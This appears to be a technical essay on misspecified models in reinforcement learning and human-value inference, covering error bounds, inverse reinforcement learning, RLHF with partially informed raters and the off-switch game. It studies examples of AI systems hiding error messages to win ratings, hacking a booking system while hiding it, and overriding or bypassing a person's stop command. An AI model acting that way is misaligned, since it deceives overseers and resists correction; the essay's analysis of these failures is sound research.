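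One test used a standard simulation in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The researchers added a second valley, where the slope pulled four times as hard, and gave the learner a model that used the same parameters for both valleys. With the model that predicted best, the car never reached its goal within the 500 steps allowed. That model's parameters were a compromise between the two valleys, although a good policy would never enter the second one. When the researchers chose parameters by the estimated reward of the resulting policy, the car reached the goal in about 100 steps, nearly as fast as with the true model.

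In another experiment, the task was to balance a plate upright in a channel of flowing water, using a model of a pole balanced in air. After learning from 45 minutes of recorded data, the reward-based method kept the plate up for the full ten seconds in all ten trials. With the best-predicting model, the plate stayed up for less than a second on average.

Choosing a model by reward has limits when states are aliased. Every model available to the agent with the software updates leads it either to always check or to always proceed, so it can earn at most 0 and may earn less. Joseph and colleagues estimate the reward of an untried policy by stitching together recorded steps, which assumes that the record shows the true state. With trial runs from a checking phase, this method would estimate the reward for always proceeding at 0.58, when the true figure is −1.1. Their guarantee that the method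 finds the best model in the class requires unlimited data in which the state is visible.

In 2020, Nathan Lambert and colleagues gave the name objective mismatch to the gap between training a model to predict and using it to earn reward. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a model has to get right for planning. A planner judges an action by its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it may lead to:

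$$r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s'),$$

where $v$ is the value of each state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they give the same results whenever the planner averages this quantity over a policy's actions.

Suppose an action leads half the time to a state worth 10 and otherwise to a state worth 0. A model that always predicts a third state, worth 5, is wrong about every outcome but still gives the action's correct average value, so it works for planning. If the goal changes and the three states become worth 10, 4 and 5, the action is worth 7 on average, but the model still values it at 5. Grimm and colleagues proved that requiring a model to give correct values for more policies and value functions can only shrink the set of models that qualify, until only the true model is left.

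They also proved that the best-predicting model in a class may not be value equivalent, even when another model in the class is. In experiments on three small control problems, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict, especially when the models had little capacity. They interpret several successful systems, including MuZero, as applications of the principle. MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned to play board and video games without being given their rules.

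Designers can use value equivalence to decide which details a model can safely omit. But they have to choose the value functions, and a natural choice is the ones the agent can represent. If the agent gives every state in a group the same value, it can use any two models with the same rewards and the same transitions between groups interchangeably. A model could then satisfy value equivalence exactly while still merging A and B. The theory also assumes that the agent has access to the true state, and Grimm and colleagues leave learning states from observations to future work.

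### What a small error costs

If a model predicts transitions correctly and its reward predictions are off by at most $\zeta$, the plan it rates highest earns at most $2\zeta$ less per step than the best plan. This is because the model can overrate the chosen plan by $\zeta$ and underrate the best one by $\zeta$. Transition errors do more harm, since one wrong state makes later predictions wrong too. A flawed model may also predict states that never occur, and *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) derives an error bound that includes the rewards predicted for those states.

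A long planning horizon can amplify a small error enormously. Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, considered an agent that trains in an imperfect simulator and plans for the worst case within a region of possible errors. If that region extends beyond the true one by an amount $\beta$, and the discount factor is $\gamma$, the relative error in the agent's values is at most

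$$\frac{\gamma\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\beta)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a $\beta$ of 0.05 gives a bound of 82%, and a $\beta$ of 0.1 gives 900%. Above 0.11 there is no guarantee. Roy and colleagues also show that ordinary methods, which assume the simulator is accurate, can end up arbitrarily far from the best policy.

These bounds use a uniform error, one that holds in every state. For the agent with the software updates, any single prediction for proceeding is off by at least 10.5 in either A or B. The bounds can then guarantee only that the agent loses at most 21 per update, which is the whole gap between the best and worst rewards.

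Li and Yang (2023), in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, use a local error instead, which averages the model's mistakes over the states that a policy actually visits. A model can then be badly wrong somewhere, as long as the agent rarely goes there. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, their algorithm loses, compared with the best policy, a total of at most about

$$\mathrm{poly}(dH)\,\big(\sqrt{K} + K\zeta\big),$$

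where $\zeta$ is now the local error, $d$ measures the complexity of the model class and $\mathrm{poly}(dH)$ is a polynomial in $d$ and $H$. Divided by $K$, the first term shrinks as the agent gathers data, but the second stays at $\zeta$ times the polynomial. More data cannot remove it.

*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* also guarantees a near-optimal policy without assuming that the model class contains the true model. The guarantee requires that some model in the class have low training error and that the exploration data be good. A model that merges A and B has trouble meeting the first condition, because the rate of B is 2% in a checking phase and 10% in a proceeding phase, and no single rate fits both.

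All these results are upper bounds on the damage, but other results show that even a small error can make a good action practically impossible to find. As Li and Yang recount, Simon Du and colleagues proved in 2019 that a slight error in approximating values can make the amount of data needed grow exponentially.

Such proofs use a problem in which one good action is hidden among a huge number of bad ones. Suppose each action has a list of 10,000 features, and a linear model predicts its reward as a weighted sum of them. With that many features, over 70 billion actions can have lists that are all nearly unrelated to one another. Suppose also that one action has a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0. Some choice of weights predicts every reward to within 0.1, so the features are approximately right. But each failed action gives almost no information about which action is the good one,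 so the agent may have to try billions of them. Du and colleagues built a similar problem from a series of two-way choices, in which 30 steps produce about a billion paths.

In 2020, Tor Lattimore, Csaba Szepesvári and Gellért Weisz proved a more positive result: by trying relatively few actions, an agent can always find one whose reward is within roughly $\zeta\sqrt{d}$ of the best, where $\zeta$ is the error and $d$ is the number of features. With an error of 0.1 and 25 features, this gap is about 0.5. With 10,000 features it is about 10, so the guarantee is useless if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Improving much on this bound can require trying almost every action.

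The local error depends on the policy, even when a model is wrong only in rare states, which is where local bounds look most useful. If the agent with the software updates ignores B, its average error about proceeding is 0.42 in the trial runs of a checking phase and 2.1 once it proceeds every time. A tester who measured the error only during the checking phase would underestimate the later error by a factor of five. The bound applies only if $\zeta$ covers the policies the agent goes on to use, including untested ones.

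The scale of rewards is a further problem, because the bounds usually assume rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose B occurs once in 10,000 updates, whatever the agent does, and proceeding in B gives a reward of −20,000. A model that leaves out B has an average error of only 0.01% of the reward range. Yet an agent that plans with this model will always proceed, and will lose an average of 1 per update instead of gaining the 1 that the model predicts. The agent would need about 30,000 updates to have a 95% chance of encountering B at least once.

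## Wrong models of people, and resistance to correction

Unlike the agent that installed software updates, which could observe its rewards, an assistant that tries to do what a person wants never observes the person's values. It has to infer them from the person's actions, using a model of how people choose. If that model leaves something out, the assistant can mistake a habit or an error for a preference.

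### Inferring values from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that would explain a given behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning finds good behaviour for a given reward function. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed the inverse method as a way for AI systems to learn human values.

People's actions depend on their values and on how they turn values into choices, so the method needs a model of choice. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list three common ones. The first assumes that people always act optimally, and the second that they get as much reward as they can while keeping their choices fairly random. The third, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that a person takes action $a$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(a)}$, where $Q(a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after $a$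 and $\beta$ measures how consistently they pick the better action. All three assume that people deviate from optimal choice only at random, if at all, so none can represent a systematic bias.

Data on behaviour alone cannot show which model of how people choose is right. Someone who picks tea over coffee 73% of the time may prefer tea and usually choose well, or prefer coffee and usually choose badly. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that favouring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem either.

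In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans described how a person's bias can be mistaken for a value. In their example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working lowers her utility by 1, and finishing early is very slightly better than finishing late. She puts the task off until the last day.

She may do this even if she cares about the paper. Suppose finishing is worth 4 to her, but she gives everything after today half weight. Working today then seems worth $-1 + 4/2 = 1$, while working tomorrow seems worth $(-1+4)/2 = 1.5$. So she plans each day to work tomorrow, until the ninth day, which is the last one available.

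An observer whose model lacks this bias expects Alice to start at once if she cares. Suppose it considers only whether or not she cares, starts with even odds, and assumes she takes the better action 80% of the time. Each day of waiting is then four times as likely if she doesn't care. After eight days, the odds that she doesn't care are $4^8$, or about 65,000 to one. When she works on the ninth day, the odds only fall to about 16,000 to one.

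The observer in Steinhardt and Evans's simulation also had to estimate how random Alice's choices were. After Alice had waited six days, it was very confident that she didn't care. When she finished on the last day, it attributed her whole record to randomness, and its estimate of whether she cared returned almost to its starting value. Another observer, whose model allowed for people who overweight the present, never became confident that Alice didn't care.

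An observer can also infer the wrong preferences if its model of a person leaves out false beliefs or forgetfulness. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer that assumes they knew this will conclude that they wanted a walk. If it ignores forgetfulness, it may conclude that someone who keeps forgetting passwords enjoys resetting them. The observer can be wrong about which options a person had, an error that *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines. For example, it may infer that a diner who never orders fish dislikes it, when the restaurant had run out.

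Long-term plans are especially easy to misread. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts correctly 99% of the time. Suppose it gives the boring task a probability of 99% every day, while a rival model includes the goal and predicts day 100 almost perfectly, but gives the boring task only 94% on the other days. The wrong model has the higher likelihood, by a factor of 1.7. With data from ten such people, the factor is about 200. If a shortcut to the goal appeared, the wrong model would predict that the person would ignore it.

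A model can predict a person's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about what the person values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in a huge range of circumstances, but a good assistant would not offer him cigarettes. One possible solution they mention is to learn only from choices that people make after careful reflection, but it is then difficult to decide what counts as careful reflection.

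Ignoring people's biases may harm inference about their values more than the biases do. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and compared observers that knew the bias with observers that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption hurt inference far more than the differences between biases did, and some biases made values easier to infer when the observer knew about them. One simulated person planned at most four steps ahead and took a nearby reward because a distant one was beyond that limit. The observer that assumed Boltzmann rationality concluded that the distant reward could not be much larger.

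### Which errors matter

Skalse and Abate set out to find which errors an observer can afford. Let $R^*$ be the person's true reward function, $g$ the way it really produces behaviour, and $f$ the way the observer assumes it does. With unlimited data, the observer settles on some reward function $R_h$ that satisfies

$$f(R_h) = g(R^*).$$

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how far $R_h$ is from $R^*$ on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and at 1 they rank them in opposite orders.

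A Boltzmann observer infers the same ranking of options whatever positive value it assumes for $\beta$. If someone picks tea 73% of the time, an observer that assumes $\beta = 1$ infers that tea is better by 1, and one that assumes $\beta = 2$ infers that it is better by 0.5. A wrong $\beta$ could still matter if an assistant served several people and assumed the same $\beta$ for all of them, because the more erratic ones would seem to have weaker preferences.

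An error in the discount factor assumed for the person is much more serious. Suppose an effort costs someone 895 now and brings a benefit worth 1,000 one step later. At a discount factor of 0.90 the benefit counts for 900, so the person's net gain is 5. An observer that assumes 0.91 can explain the same behaviour with an effort cost of 905, since $910 - 905$ is also 5. If the same effort instead brought a benefit worth 900 immediately, the person would still gain 5, but the observer would calculate a loss of 5 and turn it down on their behalf.

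Skalse and Abate proved that such failures are possible in any environment where actions affect what happens next, however close the two discount factors are. For a smaller gap, the amounts in the example need to be larger. The observer has no guarantee of getting within 0.5 of the true reward function if it is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about how the environment responds to actions. Small errors in the observed behaviour can also lead to large errors in the reward. For example, someone who picks tea 50.1% of the time slightly prefers it, but a tiny error in the record would reverse that conclusion.

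These are worst cases, and the scale exaggerates them because it ignores how strong preferences are. Reversing the ranking of someone who is almost indifferent counts as the maximum error, even though they would hardly mind. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their measure is strong and that other measures might allow weaker guarantees.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, but they began with a negative result. They proved that for any data on continuous actions, there is a possible person for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of its maximum. Suppose someone turns a dial to exactly 0.9, and the observer infers that they like high settings. The person might really like low settings and have a quirk that makes 0.9 their single most likely choice. If the quirk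 affects a narrow enough range, the observer's model of the person is almost perfect in terms of KL divergence, but it is wrong about the action that was recorded.

They consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to coincide with the recorded actions. They then ruled it out with an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, making chocolate more valuable must never cause someone who already prefers chocolate to switch to vanilla. If $\theta^*$ stands for the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, then on average

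$$\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, KL,$$

where $KL$ is the divergence between the person's real choices and the assumed ones, and $c$ measures how sharply the data favour the best-fitting parameters. A better model of people therefore guarantees a tighter bound on the error.

The bound can be loose. For a Boltzmann choice between two options that differ in value by at most 2, $c$ is about 0.1. A divergence of 0.01 then allows an error of 0.44 in the difference in value. That divergence is half the one between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, their formula gives 9.1, which is far too large to be useful.

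Their experiments are more reassuring than the bound. In small grid worlds, they simulated people who underestimated chance or cared too much about immediate rewards, and the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the model of the person. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game where players land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. An observer that assumed near-optimal play misjudged where they were trying to land. Its estimate improved steadily as the researchers mixed more of the players' real behaviour into its model, although the true behaviour isn't available to mix in outside an experiment.

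These results are compatible with those of Skalse and Abate, because the observers in each experiment had only one unknown number to learn. The same restriction reduces the error in the discounting example. If the observer already knows that the effort carries a penalty of 895, the wrong discount factor leads it to value the benefit at 989 instead of 1,000, an error of about 1%. The large errors arise when several unknown quantities can offset one another, and human values involve a great many unknowns. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which real problems rarely have.

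In the talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan (2023) said that the log-concavity assumption is probably false of people, but almost true. She concluded that better models of people will probably lead to better reward models, and that without better models of people, AI systems might pursue catastrophically bad reward models.

### Why this matters for models that understand people

Language models now know a great deal about what people want, but their training still relies on a crude model of people. Dragan, who became director for AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind in 2023, makes this argument in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024). A decade earlier, she worried that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards because it didn't know that anyone cared about it. Gemini, Google's language model, does know. But developers train language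 models on a reward inferred from human feedback, rather than to pursue what the models know people want, and they use the crude model of people to make that inference.

One of Dragan's examples is a request to book a table at a full restaurant. The model hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's reservation, and the user, who sees only a confirmed table, gives a thumbs-up. Feedback can also reward a small amount of something, such as persuasion, without showing that a large amount would be bad. These errors do little harm while a model's abilities are limited. They become dangerous when a model can competently pursue its learned goal in situations that did not come up in training. If the model also knows that people would object, hiding its actions helps it succeed.

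Developers could instead ask the model what people want and use its answer as the goal. Dragan thinks this is promising, but in one of her examples a model rejected a questionable way of making people feel happy when it had to explain its answer, and accepted it when it could only answer yes or no. Her argument therefore depends on the claim that developers can't reliably extract what a model knows about human values. That claim fits the evidence from sycophancy, where models can represent the truth and still not act on it.

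### When raters see only part of what happened

Standard RLHF assumes that people judge what the model did, but they can only judge what they saw, as in the restaurant example. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever outcome seems better according to that belief. The learner treats the ratings as judgments of what really happened, so even with unlimited comparisons, it learns to maximise how good its behaviour looks.

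Let $J$ be the true average value of a policy and $J_{obs}$ its average value in the raters' eyes. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which raters overestimate what happened, and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

$$J_{obs} = J + E^+ - E^-.$$

If training selects a policy that looks better to raters than the best policy but is worse, then $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger for the selected policy. Raters must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, which means giving up real performance to make a good impression.

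In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. The rater sees only a log. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation brings the total to 11, and a failure brings it to −4. The agent can also suppress error messages. A failure is then worth −5, because people dislike hidden failures.

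Suppose the installation succeeds half of the time. Logging errors is worth 3.5 on average, and hiding them is worth 3. But a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers. A rater who considers the two equally likely values this log at −2, the average of 1 and −5, so hiding errors appears to be worth $(11-2)/2 = 4.5$. The agent therefore learns to hide errors. It would learn to log them only if raters who saw this log thought the probability of a hidden failure was above five sixths.

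More suspicion among raters is not always better. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers. Suppose also that raters who see the ambiguous log are 90% sure it hides a failure.

| Policy | True value, 50% success | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | True value, 10% success | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
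| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

The agent now attempts an installation that will probably fail, because an honest failure looks better than stopping without an explanation. This is overjustification.

Lang and colleagues then gave the learner a correct model of what raters see and believe. In four tests with simulated raters, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it three times, once by what they considered luck. It failed in the case with 50% success, where the agent still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden a failure, so the learner can infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from the ratings. Even with a correct model of the rater, it can therefore conclude that successes with error messages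 turned off are especially valuable. Lang and colleagues also proved that when the data do determine the values, a small error in the model of raters' beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

The examples are tiny, but similar things have happened with real raters. In 2017, people watching videos of a simulated robot hand rewarded it for grasping a ball when it was only between the camera and the ball. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that RLHF could make language models better at convincing time-pressed evaluators that wrong answers and faulty programs were correct.

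Lang and Forré (2025) tried to make the correction practical in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. Nobody has beliefs about every detail of what an AI system did, so they describe a rater's belief as a list of features, each with a strength. A rating is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by how much the rater values the feature. If the learner knows that a rater thought the hand had grasped the ball, it can credit the rating to grasping rather than hovering in front of the ball.

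The ratings determine how much raters value each feature only if raters' beliefs about what the clips show vary enough. Suppose a rater gives 10 to a clip that seems to show a grasp and 12 to one that seems to show a grasp and a smooth movement. The learner can work out that a grasp is worth 10 to the rater and smoothness 2. If every clip seems to show both to the same degree, the learner can work out only that they are worth 12 together.

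The learner also has to know which features raters think in, or have another list of features that a linear formula can translate into the raters' own in a way that agrees with their beliefs. Lang and Forré, who show that such a list can work, suggest taking one from inside a large AI model but have not tested this. A long list is more likely to include what raters care about, but the learner then needs more varied beliefs to determine a value for every feature.

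### Why an uncertain agent accepts correction

Uncertainty about human values seems to give some protection against all of these errors, because an agent that isn't sure what people want has a reason to let them stop it. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell formalized this argument in the off-switch game.

Suppose Alice's assistant could withdraw her paper to free up her week. She would gain 10 if she doesn't care about the paper and lose 6 if she does, and the assistant considers both equally likely. Withdrawing it without asking is worth 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking Alice first is worth 5, because she will agree only if she gains from it. Even if she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, asking is worth 4.2. The assistant defers to her because her answer is evidence of whether she cares about the paper.

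For the same reason, the assistant defers less as it becomes more certain that Alice doesn't care. She is nine times as likely to say stop if she does care, so her saying it divides the odds that she doesn't care by nine. Withdrawing the paper is still worthwhile if the remaining odds are above 0.6 to one. The assistant would therefore go ahead against her order if its odds before she spoke were above 5.4 to one, a probability of about 84%.

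Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called this the problem of fully updated deference. The argument has five steps:

1. The agent does what its current belief predicts is best for the person, and it follows an order only because the order is evidence about what that is.
2. With enough data, its belief concentrates on the hypotheses that fit best.
3. A further order then hardly changes its belief.
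4. If the person's real goal is missing from its hypotheses, or its model of how people choose is wrong, the best-fitting hypothesis can be false.
5. The agent then treats orders that conflict with this hypothesis as mistakes and resists them.

Alice's assistant reaches this point quickly if its model leaves out procrastination. If the odds rise fourfold for each day of waiting, it would override her from the second day. The third step needs a qualification, though, because Alice's orders are also evidence. After eight days, the assistant would still obey if she told it to stop six times and it counted each order as separate evidence. If it treated the orders as one mistake repeated, it would not obey however many she gave.

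An agent that also learns how reliable people are can get stuck on a wrong hypothesis sooner. When someone's orders keep conflicting with that hypothesis, the agent can explain the conflict by concluding that the person often makes mistakes. If the assistant came to think that Alice was wrong 30% of the time instead of 10%, it would override her whenever it was more than 58% sure.

In 2017, Smitha Milli and colleagues showed that a robot that infers what people want can serve them better than one that simply obeys, if people sometimes give bad orders. They also studied how the inferring robot's performance suffers when its model leaves out something people care about or misjudges how rational they are. In 2018, Ryan Carey built examples in which an error in the agent's set of possible reward functions removed its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

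### Replies, and what they assume

If the agent has learned what people really want, it no longer needs correction, so it does no harm when it stops deferring. This is a good answer to the first three steps, but it assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true goal and that its model of people is right. In the fourth step, these assumptions do not both hold.

Designers could instead give the agent a much larger set of possible goals. This helps if the true goal is missing from the set and the prior gives it enough weight once it is added. It would not have helped in Alice's case. The assistant's original list included the hypothesis that she cares about her paper, but the assistant ruled it out because its model of how she chooses was wrong.

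Dragan recommends that systems stay uncertain about the reward. Standard RLHF doesn't do this, since it usually relies on a single reward model. She argues that tracking this uncertainty would help with accidental correlations, such as a link between emojis and good ratings, and with features that never came up in training. She adds that it would not help with systematically biased feedback.

Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should err on the side of obedience. In Alice's case, asking first gives up a little expected gain to avoid a larger loss if the assistant is wrong. An assistant that is certain she doesn't care expects to gain 10 by withdrawing the paper and 9 by asking first, since she might refuse by mistake. If the assistant is wrong, asking reduces her average loss from 6 to 0.6. But an agent that only maximises its own estimate would not ask, so the designers have to build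 in obedience as a separate rule and accept that the agent will sometimes follow bad orders.

Carey argued that obedience to a shutdown command should depend on as little as possible, for instance on one small, verified module instead of the agent's whole prior. The agent would then obey even if its prior were wrong, as long as the module was correct and the rest of the agent didn't bypass it. An agent that is certain it knows best has a reason to bypass it. Carey also described difficulties with simple versions of the idea.

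Dragan also argues that a model that doesn't know it has the wrong goal has no reason to hide what it is doing, so people will have plenty of chances to notice and correct it. She assumes that developers have trained the model to ask for oversight before consequential decisions. But the CUDA example shows that a model can conceal problems without knowing its goal is wrong. That agent suppressed error messages only because raters preferred the resulting logs, and a rater who wanted to correct it would first have had to suspect that something was missing from the log.

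## Ways to detect or withstand a misspecified model

A rater who sees only a log cannot correct what the log leaves out, and an agent likewise cannot use its own data to find mistakes about what the data leave out. Suppose again that users approve of agreement 60% of the time and of correction 80% of the time. If the chatbot with a single scale always agrees, it learns that $\theta = 0.6$, predicts 60% approval and gets 60% approval. No test of these predictions, however strict, will find a fault, because the chatbot's mistake is about correction and it never corrects anyone.

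### Checking each action separately

Now suppose the chatbot picks a fifth of its replies at random, so that a tenth of all its replies are corrections. The best-fit value of $\theta$ is then $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.56$.

| | Predicted approval | Actual approval |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 56% | 60% |
| Correction | 44% | 80% |
| All replies | 55% | 62% |

After 1,000 replies, users will have approved of about 80 of the 100 corrections, which is more than seven standard deviations above the 44 that the model predicts. A check on overall approval would need about two and a half times as much data to reach the same confidence.

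A chatbot that only updates within its class does not use this evidence and keeps agreeing. To benefit from exploration, it has to compare its best hypothesis with a less restricted description of the data, and stop relying on its class if the gap in fit is too large. The usual measure of the gap is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the data are under the less restricted description. If that description has a separate approval rate for each reply, the ratio grows by an average of 0.030 per reply when the chatbot explores, but stays at zero if it never does. After 1,000 replies with exploration, the data are about ten trillion times as probable under separate rates as under the single scale.

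A test can find an error only if it divides the data in the right way. In an earlier example, half of the users made factual claims and half showed the chatbot their poems. A chatbot that estimates approval separately for each type of reply would learn that users approve of agreement 65% of the time and of correction 70% of the time, and both figures would match its results exactly. The error appears only when someone separates the claims from the poems, a distinction the chatbot doesn't make. Repeated votes by the same people would show that users differ, though not how they differ. If each user rated two agreeing replies, 48.5% of users would approve of both, while a model that treats all users as alike predicts 42%.

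Tests can also detect errors too small to matter. If the true approval rate is 61% and the model's estimate is 60%, about 10,000 ratings are enough to reveal the error, though it may not affect any decision. With millions of ratings, almost any usable model will fail a strict test. Designers therefore also need to check whether a better-fitting model would lead the agent to choose a different action.

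### Which wrong models survive competition

Developers try out new versions of a system and keep those that perform better. *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) examines whether a similar process eliminates bad models. In its setup, each generation of agents fits its models to the previous generation's data, and models become more common when the agents using them earn more. Fudenberg and Lanzani studied what happens when a few agents adopt a larger model class.

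The old behaviour can persist if the larger class fits the existing data no better. Every equilibrium in which the agents predict the results of their own actions perfectly can therefore persist, including the one in which the chatbot always agrees. A new version with separate approval rates would have no corrections in its logs, and so no evidence that correction works better. It might still try correction if its prior favoured it, but Fudenberg and Lanzani count an equilibrium as persistent if the old behaviour can continue, even if it need not. They also left out forced experiments, which they expect to be rare. Developers can order such experiments whenever they like to test the alternative, an option that the agents in the theory mostly lack.

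Once the chatbot explores, the size of the change to its hypothesis class matters. A new version might allow the two approval rates to add up to anything between 95% and 105%. If a tenth of its replies are corrections, its best fit is 57% for agreement and 48% for correction, so it still favors agreement. A version with no assumption about the total learns the true rates, 60% for agreement and 80% for correction, and switches to correcting. Fudenberg and Lanzani proved that small enough enlargements never dislodge an equilibrium whose action is the only best one under every best-fitting hypothesis, though dropping a whole assumption sometimes does.

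A larger class of models can also leave an agent worse off. In one of their examples, a worker chooses an effort of 3, 4 or 5, which costs 0, 0.5 or 1.38. Income equals effort plus random variation. The tax is a sixth of income up to 5.33 and eleven twelfths of anything above that. The best choice is 4, which leaves the worker 2.80 on average after tax and the cost of effort. A worker who believes in a single tax rate chooses 5 and keeps 2.60. A second worker, whose model allows the rate to rise with income, sees data from an effort of 5, where income is close to the threshold and the rate rises steeply. This worker assumes that the rate rises in the same way at all incomes, cuts effort to 3 and keeps only 2.50. The second worker's model therefore loses the competition, even though it fits the data better.

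A larger model class helps most when the agent also varies its actions. Suppose sellers value an object at 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, and accept any offer of at least that much. The object is worth 3.1 more to the buyer than to the seller. Like the car buyer, this buyer doesn't realise that sellers who want more money have better objects. It always offers 2, which earns 1.90 on average, because it believes that offering 3 would earn 1.85, but offering 3 would actually earn 2.27. Dropping the assumption that the seller's price and the object's quality are independent does not help, because the buyer has never bought from a seller who wanted 3. If the buyer's own need for the object varied, so that it sometimes offered 3, dropping the assumption would let it learn the connection.

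Competition between agents can lead a wrong model to displace a correct one. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020, revised 2025) gives conditions under which this can happen when agents' rewards depend on one another's actions. One successful error resembles an illusion of control, in which an agent thinks that the outcome depends only on its own action. Such an agent acts as if it had committed to an action in advance, and its opponents adapt, much as a firm that is sure to produce a lot can make its rival produce less.

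He and Libgober also found that a wrong model can perform badly when it is rare but well once it is common, because its users then learn from different data. A small trial of a new agent among existing ones can therefore poorly predict how it will perform when most agents are like it.

### What a larger class costs

Giving the chatbot separate rates for agreement and correction adds only one number to learn. Giving it separate rates for each of 1,000 kinds of question would mean learning 2,000 numbers. Estimating one rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 ratings. If a tenth of the replies are corrections, the chatbot needs 1,000 rated replies for each kind of question to collect 100 ratings of corrections, or a million replies in all. It could learn faster by assuming that similar questions have similar rates, but that assumption might also be wrong.

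A larger model class can also add beliefs that no data constrain. A chatbot that always agrees has a definite but false belief about correction when it uses the single scale, but with separate rates that belief comes entirely from its prior, because it never corrects anyone. The problem is worse for an assistant that allows for procrastination, forgetfulness and false beliefs, because many different combinations of values and mistakes can explain the same behaviour.

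One compromise is to keep the simple class but give a little prior weight to a larger one. Suppose the chatbot starts with 99% weight on the single scale and 1% on separate rates, and treats all values within each class as equally likely. If it picks a fifth of its replies at random and otherwise agrees, separate rates typically become the more probable explanation after about 200 replies. If it always agrees, their weight stays at 1% because the two classes make identical predictions about agreement. With exploration, Bayesian updating can test the simple class and replace it, but only with an alternative that the designers thought of beforehand.

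### Learning more slowly

When designers cannot think of the right alternative, they can still change how the agent learns. In 2017, Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed that Bayesian updating can perform badly in a misspecified class even if the class contains a hypothesis that predicts well. In their main example, some observations were much noisier than others, but the model assumed constant noise. The posterior favoured needlessly complicated explanations, which predicted new data poorly.

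Their remedy is to give each observation less influence. The weight of a hypothesis after $t$ observations is proportional to

$$\mu_0(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{t} Q_\theta(y_i \mid a_i)^{\eta},$$

where $\mu_0$ is the prior and $\eta$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Setting $\eta = 1$ gives Bayes' rule. Statisticians call the version with a smaller $\eta$ tempered updating. Grünwald and van Ommen choose $\eta$ from the data, by checking which value would have led to the best predictions of each observation from the ones before it. If $\eta$ is small enough for the problem, and some technical conditions hold, the weights concentrate near the best-fit hypothesis. The price is slower learning. With $\eta = 0.1$, ten observations count as much as one did before.

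Tempering reduces overconfidence. The observer who considered only coins with a 1/4 or 3/4 chance of heads typically had odds of about $10^{38}$ to one after 10,000 tosses of a fair coin. With $\eta = 0.1$, the odds would be about 6,600 to one. The observer would still change its mind from time to time, but it would be less certain between changes.

Tempering does not change which hypothesis fits best, however, so it does not help when the best-fitting hypothesis in the class leads to the wrong action. A chatbot with a uniform prior agrees whenever it has seen more votes for agreement than against, no matter how much each vote counts. Its probability of locking in to sycophancy is therefore 8/35, or 23%, for every value of $\eta$.

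Tempering makes a non-neutral prior matter more. A chatbot that starts with the equivalent of a one-vote lead for agreement locks into sycophancy 49% of the time under Bayes' rule. With tempering at $\eta = 0.1$, it takes ten real votes to cancel that lead, and the probability rises to 99%. If the one-vote lead is for correction instead, the same tempering lowers the probability from about 6% to less than one in four million.

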